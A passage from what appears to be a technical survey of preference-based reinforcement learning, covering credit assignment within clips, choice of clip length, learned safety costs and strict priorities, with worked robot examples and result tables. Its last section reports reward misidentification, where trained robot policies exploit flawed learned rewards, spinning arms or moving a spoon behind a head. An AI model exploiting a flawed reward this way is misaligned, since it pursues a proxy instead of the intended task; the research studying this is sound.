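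Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between fragments of every length would determine the reward of every step that can occur, provided raters' errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. These fragments include single steps and empty clips, which nobody asks raters to compare. In practice, the division of credit among a clip's steps therefore depends heavily on which pairs raters see and how many.

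### Updating the policy with whole clips

A program can also avoid using the numbers for single steps on their own. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that the labels usually test the network only on totals over clips, but the learning algorithm then uses its outputs for single steps, which could be almost anything.

PAWS first fits an advantage function to the comparisons with the regret model's formula. It then scores each recorded clip τ as a whole and trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving every action in the clip the same weight:

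w(τ) = exp(A(τ) / λ)

where A(τ) is the sum of the learned advantages in the clip. This formula gives the mixture of clips with the highest average advantage that stays within a set distance of the recorded data. In the small-floor example, the clip at the start of the detour had an advantage of 0 and the clip through the hazard −1.4. With λ = 1 their weights are 1 and 0.25, and with λ = 0.5 they are 1 and 0.06.

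A good value of λ is hard to guess, so the designer instead chooses the effective number of clips, (Σw)² / Σw². The two clips count as 2 if their weights are equal, as 1.5 if λ = 1, and as 1.1 if λ = 0.5. Taranovic and colleagues set the effective number to 10 percent of the clips for robot-arm tasks and 30 percent for walking and running. In a separate test on three arm tasks, 10 percent worked best with 500 comparisons, but a much larger share worked better with only 50.

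The main test used ten simulated arm tasks, with 50 or 500 comparisons of 64-step clips. The recordings came from four policies of different skill. A script labelled the pairs using the best policy's action probabilities, so the labels suited the regret model that PAWS assumes. The table gives average success in percent.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the recordings | 46 | 57 |
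| Contrastive preference learning | 43 | 68 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 | 74 |
| Single-step updates, simple network | 40 | 67 |
| Single-step updates, transformer | 44 | 63 |
| PAWS, simple network | 51 | 78 |
| PAWS, transformer | 52 | 78 |

The last four rows bear most directly on the mismatch, because they differ only in the network and in whether the policy update uses whole clips or single steps. With 500 comparisons, whole clips gave 78 percent and single steps 63 to 67. With 50 comparisons, the single-step versions did worse than imitating everything and ignoring the labels. Taranovic and colleagues conclude that whole clips help most when labels are scarce, but the table doesn't clearly support this, because whole clips led by 8 to 11 points with 50 comparisons and by 11 to 15 with 500. PAWS's lead over the Preference Transformer with 50 comparisons is too small to mean much.

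On four walking and running tasks, the better of the two PAWS versions had the highest return at both budgets. The choice of network mattered more on these tasks. With 50 comparisons, PAWS with the simple network had a return of 810 on one running task, compared with 1,019 for plain imitation.

The team also varied the length of the clips. With one-step clips, the two kinds of update are identical. Single-step updates got much worse as the clips grew to about 16 steps and stayed poor at greater lengths, while PAWS changed far less. The team used fewer pairs for longer clips to keep the number of recorded steps similar, for example 20,000 pairs of 32-step clips and 10,000 pairs of 64-step clips. Having fewer labels could therefore explain some of the decline, although PAWS had the same labels and did not decline as much.

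In another test, the team trained one network on 500 comparisons of 64-step clips, then cut the clips into shorter pieces only for the policy update. Success fell from 78.2 percent with full clips to 75.8 percent with 32 steps, 69.9 percent with 16 and 64.3 percent with 8. The labels and the network stayed the same, so the drop must come from applying the network to clips shorter than those it was trained on.

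It is less clear that PAWS assigns credit correctly within a clip. Taranovic and colleagues measured how closely the learned policy and the expert agreed on which actions in a clip were more likely, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.22 with whole-clip updates and 0.05 with single-step updates. PAWS mostly avoids having to judge each action separately by giving all the actions in a clip equal credit. This works well when each recording comes from a policy that is consistently good or consistently poor, because an action in a good clip is then probably a good action.

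Giving every step in a clip the same weight works less well when recordings are of mixed quality. In the clip through the hazard, the robot's first move is a mistake and the next two correctly take it to the goal, but all three get the weight 0.25. Taranovic and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect single-step weights to do better when quality varies from one action to the next. They also note that the best effective number of clips depends on the amount of data, and that they tested only simulated robots, with little human feedback.

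The human feedback came from ten people who were not among the authors. Each compared 50 pairs for pressing a button and 50 for opening a door, with no option to declare a tie, and each training run used one person's answers. On the door task, the two versions of PAWS succeeded 82 and 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the Preference Transformer and 74 percent for plain imitation. On the button task, PAWS reached 56 and 57 percent and the Preference Transformer 55, and only the lead over plain imitation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The human test didn't include the single-step versions of PAWS, so its results support the system as a whole more than the argument about the mismatch.

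### Weights from a demonstration

Gao and colleagues keep the step reward and bring in extra information to divide the credit. Their method, search-based preference weighting, needs at least one recording of an expert doing the task. For every step in a labelled clip, the program finds the most similar combination of state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance d between them. The step's weight is

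w_t = exp(−d_t / T) / Σ exp(−d_k / T)

where the sum runs over all the steps in the clip and the temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour close matches. The program then fits a reward with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, except that it multiplies each step's reward by its weight before adding them up. Steps that resemble the expert's get larger updates.

The method used one demonstration and scripted labels on eight simulated arm tasks. Average success was 62 percent with 100 labels and 69 percent with 200, compared with 45 and 42 percent for an ordinary step reward. Results on a single task often varied by 10 to 15 points between training runs. The weighting itself seems to help, since the best of three other ways to combine the same demonstration with the labels averaged only 47 and 45 percent. Part of the gain over the ordinary method could still come from having a demonstration,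 which that method lacked. In a test with 200 human labels, the method closed a box in 56 percent of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 70 percent, compared with 19 and 39 percent for the Preference Transformer.

The learned rewards also looked more like the true ones, with clear peaks at the steps that mattered. Resembling the expert is a good sign of progress on these tasks, but relying on it is riskier when a run fails because of something the expert never did. Suppose the demonstration follows the safe detour, the run's move into the hazard is at a distance of 2 from its nearest match in the demonstration, and all the other moves match exactly. At T = 0.7, the best temperature in the team's tests, the hazard move gets about one seventeenth of the weight of any other move, so the program learns slowest about the step that made the rater reject the run.

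The weights also add up to 1 in every clip, so the score is an average rather than a total. A penalty of 0.1 per step lowers the score by 0.1 whether the run takes 18 steps or 28. In the gradient example, this would prevent the false conclusion that extra steps carry little penalty, but it would also prevent the program from learning a fixed penalty per step from the length of a run.

PAWS and search-based weighting have not been tested against each other, and their success rates come from different recordings. PAWS seems the safer choice when no demonstration exists or when failures involve unusual events, as long as the recordings are fairly even in quality.

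### What shorter clips add

Dividing credit among five steps is easier than dividing it among thirty, so one might cut the runs into shorter clips and collect more labels. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, calculated how much this helps with a simpler kind of label, where a rater gives one clip a thumbs up or down. The probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the clip's total reward. If the program cuts runs of H steps into m equal clips, and no step's reward exceeds r_max in size, their bound on the total shortfall during learning contains the factor

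exp(H · r_max / 2m)

For runs of 30 steps with a maximum reward of 0.5 per step, the factor is about 1,800 for whole runs, 12 when each run is split into three clips, and 3.5 when it is split into six. Du and colleagues prove that nearly the same exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. When the total reward is large, the rater almost always gives a thumbs up, so the answer barely distinguishes a good run from a better one.

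If the rater instead reports the total reward of each clip, with some random error, the length of the clips hardly matters. Long clips therefore do damage more by reducing a total to a yes or no than by adding the steps together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same pattern in larger problems, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also let the program choose where to cut each run. In their bound, clips of equal length did best, and cutting according to what happened in the run gained little.

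These results don't carry over directly to comparisons. The safe run and the hazardous run in the gradient example, with scores of 7.2 and 6.2, would each get a thumbs up more than 99 percent of the time, so thumbs-up labels would hardly separate them. A rater comparing the two picks the safe one 73 percent of the time, which is much more informative. Comparisons become predictable only when the runs' total scores differ greatly. Long runs can still differ that much, so shorter clips may help, but the exponential factor overstates the benefit for pairs of similar runs.

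### The raters' forecasts and the best length

Shorter clips also make raters guess more about what happens next. Assmus and colleagues built this guessing into SP3O, which trains a policy from clips without a reward model or a value function. SP3O cuts the current policy's runs into clips of L steps, pairs them at random and collects several votes on each pair. It converts the share of votes into a difference in score by reversing the logistic formula. In proportion to that difference, it makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely. It also limits how much each update can change the policy.

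All the actions in a clip share the credit here too, and the program relies on averaging over many clips to separate good actions from bad ones. The score covers the reward during the clip plus the rater's forecast of the reward the current policy will receive afterwards. Assmus and colleagues prove that if the forecasts are accurate, clips from the current policy give, on average, the same direction of improvement as whole runs.

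When the forecasts are wrong, the length of the clips matters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most

```
(1 / (1 − γ)) · √( L · log(2/δ) / N )   +   γ^(L−1) · ν
```

where γ is the discount factor, N is the total number of steps the rater watches, and ν is the largest error in a forecast. Longer clips mean fewer clips for the same viewing time, so the average is noisier and the first term grows. But the forecast then begins later, and discounting reduces the effect of its errors, so the second term shrinks.

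As an example, take γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ν = 3. The table gives the bound for two amounts of viewing.

| Clip length | 1,000 steps watched | 10,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.33 | 2.40 |
| 14 | 3.04 | 1.48 |
| 28 | 3.39 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 4.31 | 1.38 |

The best length is about 14 steps for the smaller budget and 28 for the larger one. The bound treats each clip's score as known, so it omits the error that arises when the program infers differences in score from votes.

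Assmus and colleagues found the same trend on a simulated running robot. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps at six budgets, and the best length rose with the budget. They also tested SP3O, using clips of 5, 20 or 50 steps, against three methods that compare whole runs. As the runs got longer, SP3O improved on a swimming robot while the other methods got worse. On the running robot, SP3O and one other method held steady while the other two declined. On a four-legged robot, SP3O and one other method improved. With the longest runs, at least one clip length beat all three other methods on all three robots, though a designer wouldn't know in advance which one.

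The raters in these tests were simulated, and they knew how each run continued after the clip ended, because their forecast was the reward the robot actually went on to collect in the recording. They watched as many steps for SP3O as for two of its rivals and more than for the third, but SP3O's labels also contained information from beyond those steps. With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 20, each SP3O update takes 2,250 pairs with 50 votes each, which adds up to more than 11 million votes over 100 updates. The researchers accept that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to get, and suggest a rule-based or AI rater.

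They also trained a language model to write less toxic text, comparing either single sentences or whole continuations. When the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while the other two methods took longer. An automatic classifier supplied the labels. Toxicity is suited to sentence-level comparison because one can usually recognise a toxic sentence without reading the rest.

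### A missed deadline and a rule for choosing the length

Lateness is harder to recognise from a fragment. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away and the robot waits ten steps before driving straight there. It arrives at step 30, one step too late. If the run is cut into five-step clips, two show waiting and four show faultless driving. Without a clock on the screen, the last clip looks like a successful arrival, and the rater will prefer it to almost any clip that doesn't reach the goal.

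If the step count is on the screen and in the reward model's input, the reward model can learn from the last clip alone to give a late arrival a lower reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm estimates how each action affects later rewards, so it can attribute the late arrival to the waiting. The rater doesn't have to identify which waits caused the delay. A clip from the middle of the run is less useful, even with a clock, because the rater must guess whether the robot will make up the lost time.

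Short clips work very well for hazards. If only one of two five-step clips enters a hazard, the step cost cancels and the label changes only the hazard penalty. In the gradient example, which compared whole runs, 99 percent of the change in the score difference came from the step cost. But clips of equal length can't be used to estimate the step cost, as in the delivery game, so the designer still needs some pairs of complete runs with different arrival times.

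Christiano and colleagues chose their clip length by timing the raters. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Longer clips were more useful than short ones but less useful per frame, so the team used the shortest clips for which this proportion held, which lasted one to two seconds. On the simulated robots, single frames would have needed many more comparisons to give the same results. Timing raters can't reveal whether a clip that is easy to follow leaves out something they need to judge.

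A reasonable rule is to use the shortest clip that raters can easily understand and that includes the event their verdict depends on. For the 30-step task, this means complete runs for questions about deadlines or about the goal versus the subgoal, and clips of perhaps five steps for questions about hazards.

The designer can test the choice of clip length with a small trial, collecting labels at two or three lengths, with equal rater time for each, and fitting a reward to each set. The designer then checks how well each reward predicts the raters' verdicts on a separate set of complete runs. If the reward from short clips predicts these about as well as the reward from long ones, the designer can keep the short clips. If it does worse mainly on runs that end near the deadline, the short clips are probably cutting off something the raters need to see. With PAWS, which updates the policy on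 whole clips, the designer can err on the long side, as long as the clips don't mix good and bad behaviour too much.

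## Keeping safety separate from speed

Clips of a robot entering a hazard can teach the reward model that hazards are bad, but the model also has to learn how many extra steps it is worth taking to avoid one. The score in the earlier examples gives 10 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.1 per step and 2 per hazard entry, so one entry is worth 20 saved steps. On the small floor, the robot still avoids the hazard because the detour takes only six extra steps. On a larger floor, the safe route might take 29 steps and a route through one hazard only 5. The safe run would then score 7.1 and the hazardous run 7.5, so the trained robot would drive through the hazard, even though both runs meet the 30-step limit and the safe one ranks higher under the instruction.

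A penalty of 3 would fix this case, since two on-time runs differ by at most 28 steps, or 2.8 points. But if the designer reuses the reward for a task with a limit of 100 steps, the robot will again enter a hazard to save more than 30 steps. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, call this a finite exchange rate. They point out that a fixed weight preserves a priority only if the designer knows how large each objective can get. Their example is a delivery robot that should stay off lawns but can cross far more grass on a long route than on a short one.

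If runs last at most 30 steps, any penalty above 12.5 ranks every safe run on this floor, even one in which the robot just waits, above every unsafe run. But as with the rewards for the three tiers, ranking the runs correctly doesn't determine how much risk the robot should accept when the outcome depends on chance.

### Penalties, limits and strict priorities

The alternative is to keep a separate *cost*, a number that counts unsafe events. Let R be a run's return without any hazard penalty and C its number of hazard entries. A designer can then combine them in at least four ways:

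```
penalty            maximise average(R − λC)
average limit      maximise average(R)  subject to  average(C) ≤ d
limit on each run  maximise average(R)  subject to  C ≤ d in every run
strict priority    minimise average(C), then use average(R) to break ties
```

Three routes to the goal show how much the choice matters:

| Route | Steps | Chance of one hazard entry | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 6 | 50% | 9.4 |
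| Through the middle | 18 | 5% | 8.2 |
| The long way | 28 | 0% | 7.2 |

With a penalty of 2, the robot always takes the edge, which scores 8.4 on average, against 8.1 for the middle and 7.2 for the long way. With an average limit of 0.1 entries, the best policy takes the edge in one run out of nine and the middle in the rest, which exactly meets the limit. With a limit of zero on each run, the robot always goes the long way. A strict priority for safety has the same result in this example.

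Those last two rules differ when nothing is completely safe. If a forklift might hit the robot even while it waits, no policy can guarantee zero entries, but a strict priority still selects the least dangerous policy. A strict priority also gives up any amount of speed for a tiny gain in safety. For example, it would choose a 300-step route to lower the chance of a hazard from 0.02 to 0.01 percent. A limit of one entry per run would still let the robot take the edge every time.

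The step-limit task of Abel and colleagues is an ordering of trajectories, so "safely" describes each run. A run belongs in the top tier only if C = 0, which makes a limit of zero on each run the closest of the four rules. An average limit is a poor match because it lets the robot make up for a dangerous run with several safe ones. However, the ordering only puts unsafe runs in a lower tier and doesn't forbid them.

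If every route carries some risk, someone has to decide what share of unsafe runs is tolerable. A limit on the average cost can express this if the designer sets the cost of a run to 1 when it has one or more hazard entries and to 0 otherwise. A limit of 0.01 then means at most one unsafe run in 100. Counting the cost only once per run requires the same hazard bit as before. If the cost counts entries instead, one run with ten entries adds as much to the total as ten runs with one entry each.

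### Enforcing a limit with an adjustable penalty

Most training programs enforce an average limit by turning it back into a penalty and adjusting the size of the penalty as they go:

```
policy:      maximise  average(R) − λ · (average(C) − d)
multiplier:  λ  ←  max(0, λ + step size · (average(C) − d))
```

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. While the robot exceeds the limit, λ rises and the penalty for hazards grows. When the robot is below the limit, λ falls and the robot can go faster. The designer chooses the limit d, which is easier to explain and defend than a choice of how many steps one hazard is worth.

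The three routes also show a weakness of this method. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the step size is 1 and λ starts at 2. The edge scores best while λ is below 2.67, and the middle route scores best above that. Each training round on the edge raises λ by 0.4, and each round on the middle route lowers it by 0.05. Training settles into a cycle of one round on the edge and eight on the middle route. The average over the cycle is exactly 0.1 entries per run, but no single round produces a policy with that average. If training stops on an edge round, the robot will enter a hazard in half its runs. A real policy changes more gradually, so the swings would be less extreme.

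Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this difficulty is general. In some problems with limits, no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the best policy. Their remedy is to make the multiplier part of the state and keep updating it while the agent acts, so the robot would keep switching routes in the right proportion. *Saute RL* (2022) also adds information to the state, but aims to satisfy the limits with probability one instead of on average. According to that paper, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' algorithm may not train a policy that achieves this.

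The multiplier also swings in practice. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports this in a grid world, where the program used a multiplier to infer a constraint from an expert's behaviour. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit at every state, so it needs a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. It adds an extra penalty term to keep that network's training stable.

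### Learning the cost from raters

A simulator can count hazard entries, but it is much harder to write down what makes a car's overtaking manoeuvre unsafe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, therefore learn the cost from raters, while the designer supplies the reward for the task itself. For each pair of runs, the rater picks the safer one and also marks each run as safe or unsafe. A network gives every step a cost, and Ĉ is the (discounted) total over a run:

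```
P(run 1 is safer than run 2)  =  logistic( Ĉ(run 2) − Ĉ(run 1) )
P(a run is safe)              =  logistic( −Ĉ(run) )
```

As with rewards, comparisons alone don't determine where zero is on the learned scale, so they can't set a limit. The safe and unsafe labels determine the zero point. Li and colleagues treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary run that is exactly at the limit and has a learned cost of 0. A run with a learned cost of −2 then has an 88 percent chance of being labeled "safe", and a run with a learned cost of 1 has a 27 percent chance. The Lagrange multiplier works as before, with the learned cost in place of the true cost and a limit of 0.

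### How a correct ranking can hide danger

Whether an agent meets a limit on average cost depends on how large the costs are, and rankings give little information about their size. Suppose the true limit is 20 collisions per run, and an agent has nine runs with 15 collisions and one with 85. The average is 22, so the agent breaks the limit. Suppose the fitted model gives the nine runs a cost of −1 and the bad run a cost of 4. It ranks every pair and classifies every run correctly, but its average is −0.5, so training continues as if the agent were safe.

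Li and colleagues observe that the fitted costs tend to spread evenly around their centre, while true costs often have a long tail of very bad runs. For example, one collision can leave a robot in a position where more collisions follow. The Bradley–Terry loss does little to correct this mismatch, because a difference of 5 between two fitted costs already makes the right answer more than 99 percent likely.

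Their correction is a *dead zone*. For runs that the rater marked unsafe, the loss uses

P(unsafe) = logistic(Ĉ − δ)

with δ above 0, so a learned cost just over the limit no longer counts as a good fit. At Ĉ = 4, a dead zone of 1 makes the loss push the cost upwards about 2.6 times as hard as before. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, every unsafe run ends up with a higher learned cost than it would without the dead zone.

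The proof shows that the tail gets heavier, but not that it reaches the right weight. In the example with ten runs, the average would cross the limit only if the bad run's learned cost were above 9. If the bad run had only 25 collisions, the order of the runs and their safe or unsafe labels would be the same, but the true average would be 16, well within the limit. The program can distinguish the two cases only if other runs show how much each collision adds to the cost. During training it also adjusts δ until the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that raters marked unsafe. That share is one in ten in both cases, so the adjustment can't distinguish them either.

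### Results on the Goal task

The main experiments used simulated robots. In the Goal task, a robot drives to a target while avoiding hazards and vases, and a new target appears each time it reaches one. Each collision counts as 1, and the total may average at most 20 per episode of 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | Return | True cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
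| Oracle, trained on the true cost | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 23.4 | 18.5 |
| Standard Bradley–Terry cost | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 |

Even the oracle, a version of the training algorithm that is given the cost, goes slightly over the limit. The new method stays under the limit with almost the same return. RLSF, an earlier method that learns whether each step is safe, overestimates costs when raters judge long stretches of behaviour, so the resulting robot is too cautious to achieve much.

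The standard model's failure would be hard to notice without the true cost. Its average learned cost was 0.12, which put the robot almost exactly at the limit. It also ranked 85 percent of pairs correctly, close to the new method's 87 percent. In a harder task with buttons and moving obstacles, the standard model ranked pairs slightly better than the new method (82 percent versus 80). But its robot had an average cost of 50.8, above the limit of 40, while the new method's robot averaged 37.5. A designer who checks a learned cost only by its accuracy on comparisons could easily pick the one that leads to more dangerous behavior.

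On the Goal task, a larger dead zone lowered the cost, from 28.1 without one to 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. Collecting new labels during training also helped. When the program learned the cost only from labels collected beforehand, the final cost was 22.7. Another term in the loss encourages the learned costs to differ between runs so that the policy gets a clearer signal. Without it, the final cost was about the same, but the return fell from 23.4 to 20.7.

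The new method isn't always the better choice. On a walking task with a cost limit of 5, the standard model also met the limit, with a cost of 4.9, and had a higher return than the new method (2,807 versus 2,659). On a task where the robot pushes a box, the new method met the limit, but its return was about a third lower than the oracle's.

The labels were also much better than people could provide. A script used the true cost to produce 20,000 labels, 18,000 before training and 2,000 during it. The runs labelled before training came from an agent trained on the same cost. To mark a run as safe, a person would have to judge whether it contained more than 20 collisions in up to 1,000 steps. The method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency. In a separate test with 10 percent of the preference labels wrong, the learned cost distribution was more than twice as far from the true one.

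It also limits only the average cost, although the raters judge individual runs. If safe runs have a learned cost of −1 and unsafe runs a cost of 2, a third of all runs can be unsafe without breaking the limit. For a task that asks the robot to reach the goal "safely", limiting the average predicted probability that a run is unsafe would be closer to the meaning. Averages can also mislead within a single run. *MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) scores each recording by its most dangerous steps, since long uneventful stretches would dilute an average, and lets the user choose a safety setting from 0 to 1 instead of comparing runs.

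### Many goals, one safety standard

Li and colleagues need raters who can judge safety on its own. People usually give one overall verdict, in which their view of safety is mixed with whatever else they want. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* tries to recover the safety part from a crowd whose members have different goals but consider the same things unsafe. In its model, each rater's reward is a personal part plus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step. If runs have L steps and

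K > 2 · L · (the largest personal reward for one step, in size)

then every rater prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. A single reward fitted to unlimited comparisons from the whole crowd will rank them the same way. The condition is cautious: for the 30-step robot it requires a penalty above 594, although 12.5 was enough.

One could add this fitted reward to the reward for a new task, but it also contains the raters' personal goals. With unlimited data, the fit ranks a run by how often raters, on average, would prefer it to another run chosen at random. If nine raters in ten want parcels taken to the east door, the fitted reward will reward the robot for going east, even when the new task is at the west door. The paper proves that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the fitted ranking is identical to that group's.

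The proposed method combines behaviours instead of rewards. A network sorts the comparisons by the kind of rater who seems to have made them, and the program trains a policy for each kind. For a new task, another policy chooses at every step which of these to follow, using only the new task's reward. The policies it chooses from should all avoid what the crowd considers unsafe, but the robot will repeat any mistakes they make.

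Safety costs in the six simulated environments were scaled so that an agent trained on the task reward alone had a cost of 1.00. The two versions of the method had average costs of 0.02 and 0.03, and they earned 92 and 93 percent of the task reward of an agent that knew the true safety penalty. Adding the two rewards with equal weight gave a cost of 0.05 and only 82 percent of the task reward. Results varied by environment, and in one called Reach, one version of the method had a cost of 0.17, more than the 0.10 from adding the rewards.

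Raters only make ordinary comparisons, with no safety labels, but the comparisons must be grouped by rater. The raters must also agree on what is unsafe and care about it more than about their own goals. In this study, a script simulated all the raters, which guaranteed both conditions. With real people, the program would treat a disagreement about whether driving close to a wall is dangerous as another difference in goals. The method also has no adjustable limit on unsafe runs, so a designer can't use it to require at most one in 100.

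### When neither run is better

A rater may be unable to choose between a fast run through a hazard and a slow safe one. Most programs discard that answer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, use it as evidence that two objectives conflict. Raters choose among four answers: the first run is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The model gives each run a separate score for each objective. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first run's lead on each. Every possible answer then gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

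```
first is better      (δ1 + δ2) / 2
second is better    −(δ1 + δ2) / 2
equally good         α
incomparable         0.71 · γ · |δ1 − δ2| + β
```

The constants α and β describe how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive the rater is to conflict. For example, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the rater calls the pair incomparable with probability 0.70 if the first run leads by 3 on speed and trails by 3 on safety, and prefers the first run with probability 0.88 if it leads by 3 on both.

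The designer must know the number of objectives in advance and tell the raters what they are. Raters also need a separate answer for not having seen enough, as on the form for the step limit, because the model treats "incomparable" as a real conflict. Even with unlimited and varied comparisons, the program can recover two objectives only up to swapping them and up to an unknown scale for the conflict between them, so somebody has to work out which one is safety, for example by checking which score drops when the robot enters a hazard. With three objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the answers equally well, and the guarantees are vacuous for more than three. The evidence so far is mostly theoretical, with a small grid world as an illustration.

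The result is a set of policies that balance speed and safety differently, and the designer still has to choose one. This suits a designer who hasn't decided how to weigh the two. It works less well with the step-limit instruction, which already ranks a safe, on-time trip to the goal above any unsafe one, so a rater who calls such a pair incomparable has misread the task.

### Giving safety strict priority

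Jia and How enforce a strict priority without asking raters for any comparisons. An operator supplies a formula for each cost and puts the costs in order. The method leaves an existing robot policy unchanged and adjusts the paths it proposes. If g is the cost with priority and f the less important one, the program moves each path a small distance in the direction opposite to

```
∇f + λ∇g      where  λ = max( 0, (φ − ∇f·∇g) / |∇g|² )
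```

Here ∇f and ∇g are the directions in which each cost rises fastest, and φ is the decrease in g that the program currently requires. If lowering f already lowers g by enough, λ is zero. Otherwise the program adds just enough of ∇g to lower g by φ. For example, if a move to the right would take the path off a lawn but closer to a curb the robot can't climb, the correction cancels that move and may add a small one to the left. Because the program recalculates λ for every path at every adjustment, no one needs to find a single weight that works everywhere. The protection is approximate because it relies on small moves.

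The program then chooses among 16 adjusted paths. It first keeps those whose g is within a small tolerance of the lowest. From these it keeps the paths with the lowest f, and from those the ones that make the most progress. The tolerance prevents a negligible difference in g from overriding f and progress.

In a simulated delivery task, avoiding curbs took priority over staying off lawns. The researchers chose 60 trips on which the direct route usually crossed a curb, a lawn, or both, and made sure that each trip had a usable route on pavement. The table gives averages per set of 60 trips, over three repeats.

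| Method | Trips completed | Metres on lawn per trip | Failures at a step or curb | Metres driven per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sum, three tuned settings | 49.7–51.0 | 6.3–6.8 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Strict priority | 56.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

The strict method's advantage depends on how much the costs vary from trip to trip. On tasks where a robot arm moved objects short distances, a well-tuned weighted sum did equally well but was harder to tune. In a test with fixed obstacles, the strict method succeeded every time with any setting from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum did so only with a weight of 1.

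The longer routes would be a problem for a robot with a step limit. The adjustments also account for only a short distance ahead, and in three of the 180 trips they led the robot into a low-cost area that it couldn't leave without climbing a curb. A robot with a deadline also needs to plan further ahead. If the safe route to the goal takes 35 steps, the robot has to recognise this near the start, while it can still reach the subgoal in time.

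## How the result goes wrong and how to check it

Even with safety kept separate, a trained robot can fail for several reasons. There may be no Markov reward that fits the ordering, the program may have credited the wrong steps, or the learned cost may understate rare disasters. The comparisons may also be faulty, or training may take the policy into situations that no comparison covered. These last two problems are easy to miss because accuracy on held-out comparisons, the most common check, often stays high.

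### A reward that predicts choices and fails the task

Causal confusion can arise if the safe routes in the training data are all longer than the routes through hazards. A reward for taking more steps then predicts the raters' choices as well as a penalty for hazards does. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a visual example in which raters always prefer a robot that picks up a large red box to one that picks up a small blue box. A reward based on size then fits their choices as well as one based on colour.

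*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that has low error on test comparisons but produces a policy that does badly under the true reward. The paper covers three simulated robot-arm tasks, with 52,326 scripted comparisons for each. The table gives averages over three training runs.

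| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned return of the first policy | Learned return of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher return than the successful one on every task, so the fault was in the reward and not in the policy training.

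In most recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The program learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. For example, the signed difference could fall from 20 centimetres to 0 as the spoon reaches the mouth, then to −20 when the spoon is behind the head. So the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and sometimes past it.

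The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement coincided with slightly higher rewards, so the program gave speed a small positive weight. An arm can spin fast enough for even that small weight to outweigh everything else. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds improved this robot's performance almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help with feeding, because that task depends on the misused input.

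More data, a larger network, error-free labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs did not solve the scratching task. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had just completed a scratch. The hazard bit and the step counter serve the same purpose for the step limit, since they give the network information it would otherwise have to infer from positions.

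High test accuracy is weak evidence that a learned reward is correct, because the test pairs usually come from the same kinds of runs as the training pairs and so contain the same coincidences. Tien and colleagues trained some rewards that reached 99.5 percent accuracy on validation pairs but led to worse behaviour than others that were trained on less data and reached 98.5 percent.

The obvious remedy is to collect pairs in which the features no longer occur together, such as a slow run through a hazard and a fast safe one. Hwang and colleagues instead ask for a reason with each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation of runs. The program splits each run's score into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the first part to predict the choice. The stricter of two versions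 also trains the remainders of the two runs to be equal.

They tested the rewards on pairs with the colours swapped, so that the small box was red. Accuracy under such shifts was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines, and policies for new tasks did up to twice as well. One of the baselines also used the reasons, but only as an extra prediction target, so how the reasons are used seems to matter. The method can't help when the rater gives a wrong or incomplete reason, and the designer still has to think of the swap before testing for it.

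*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length and style as typical misleading features in chatbots. A policy can also learn to rely on a coincidence even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

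### Runs that score well and look bad

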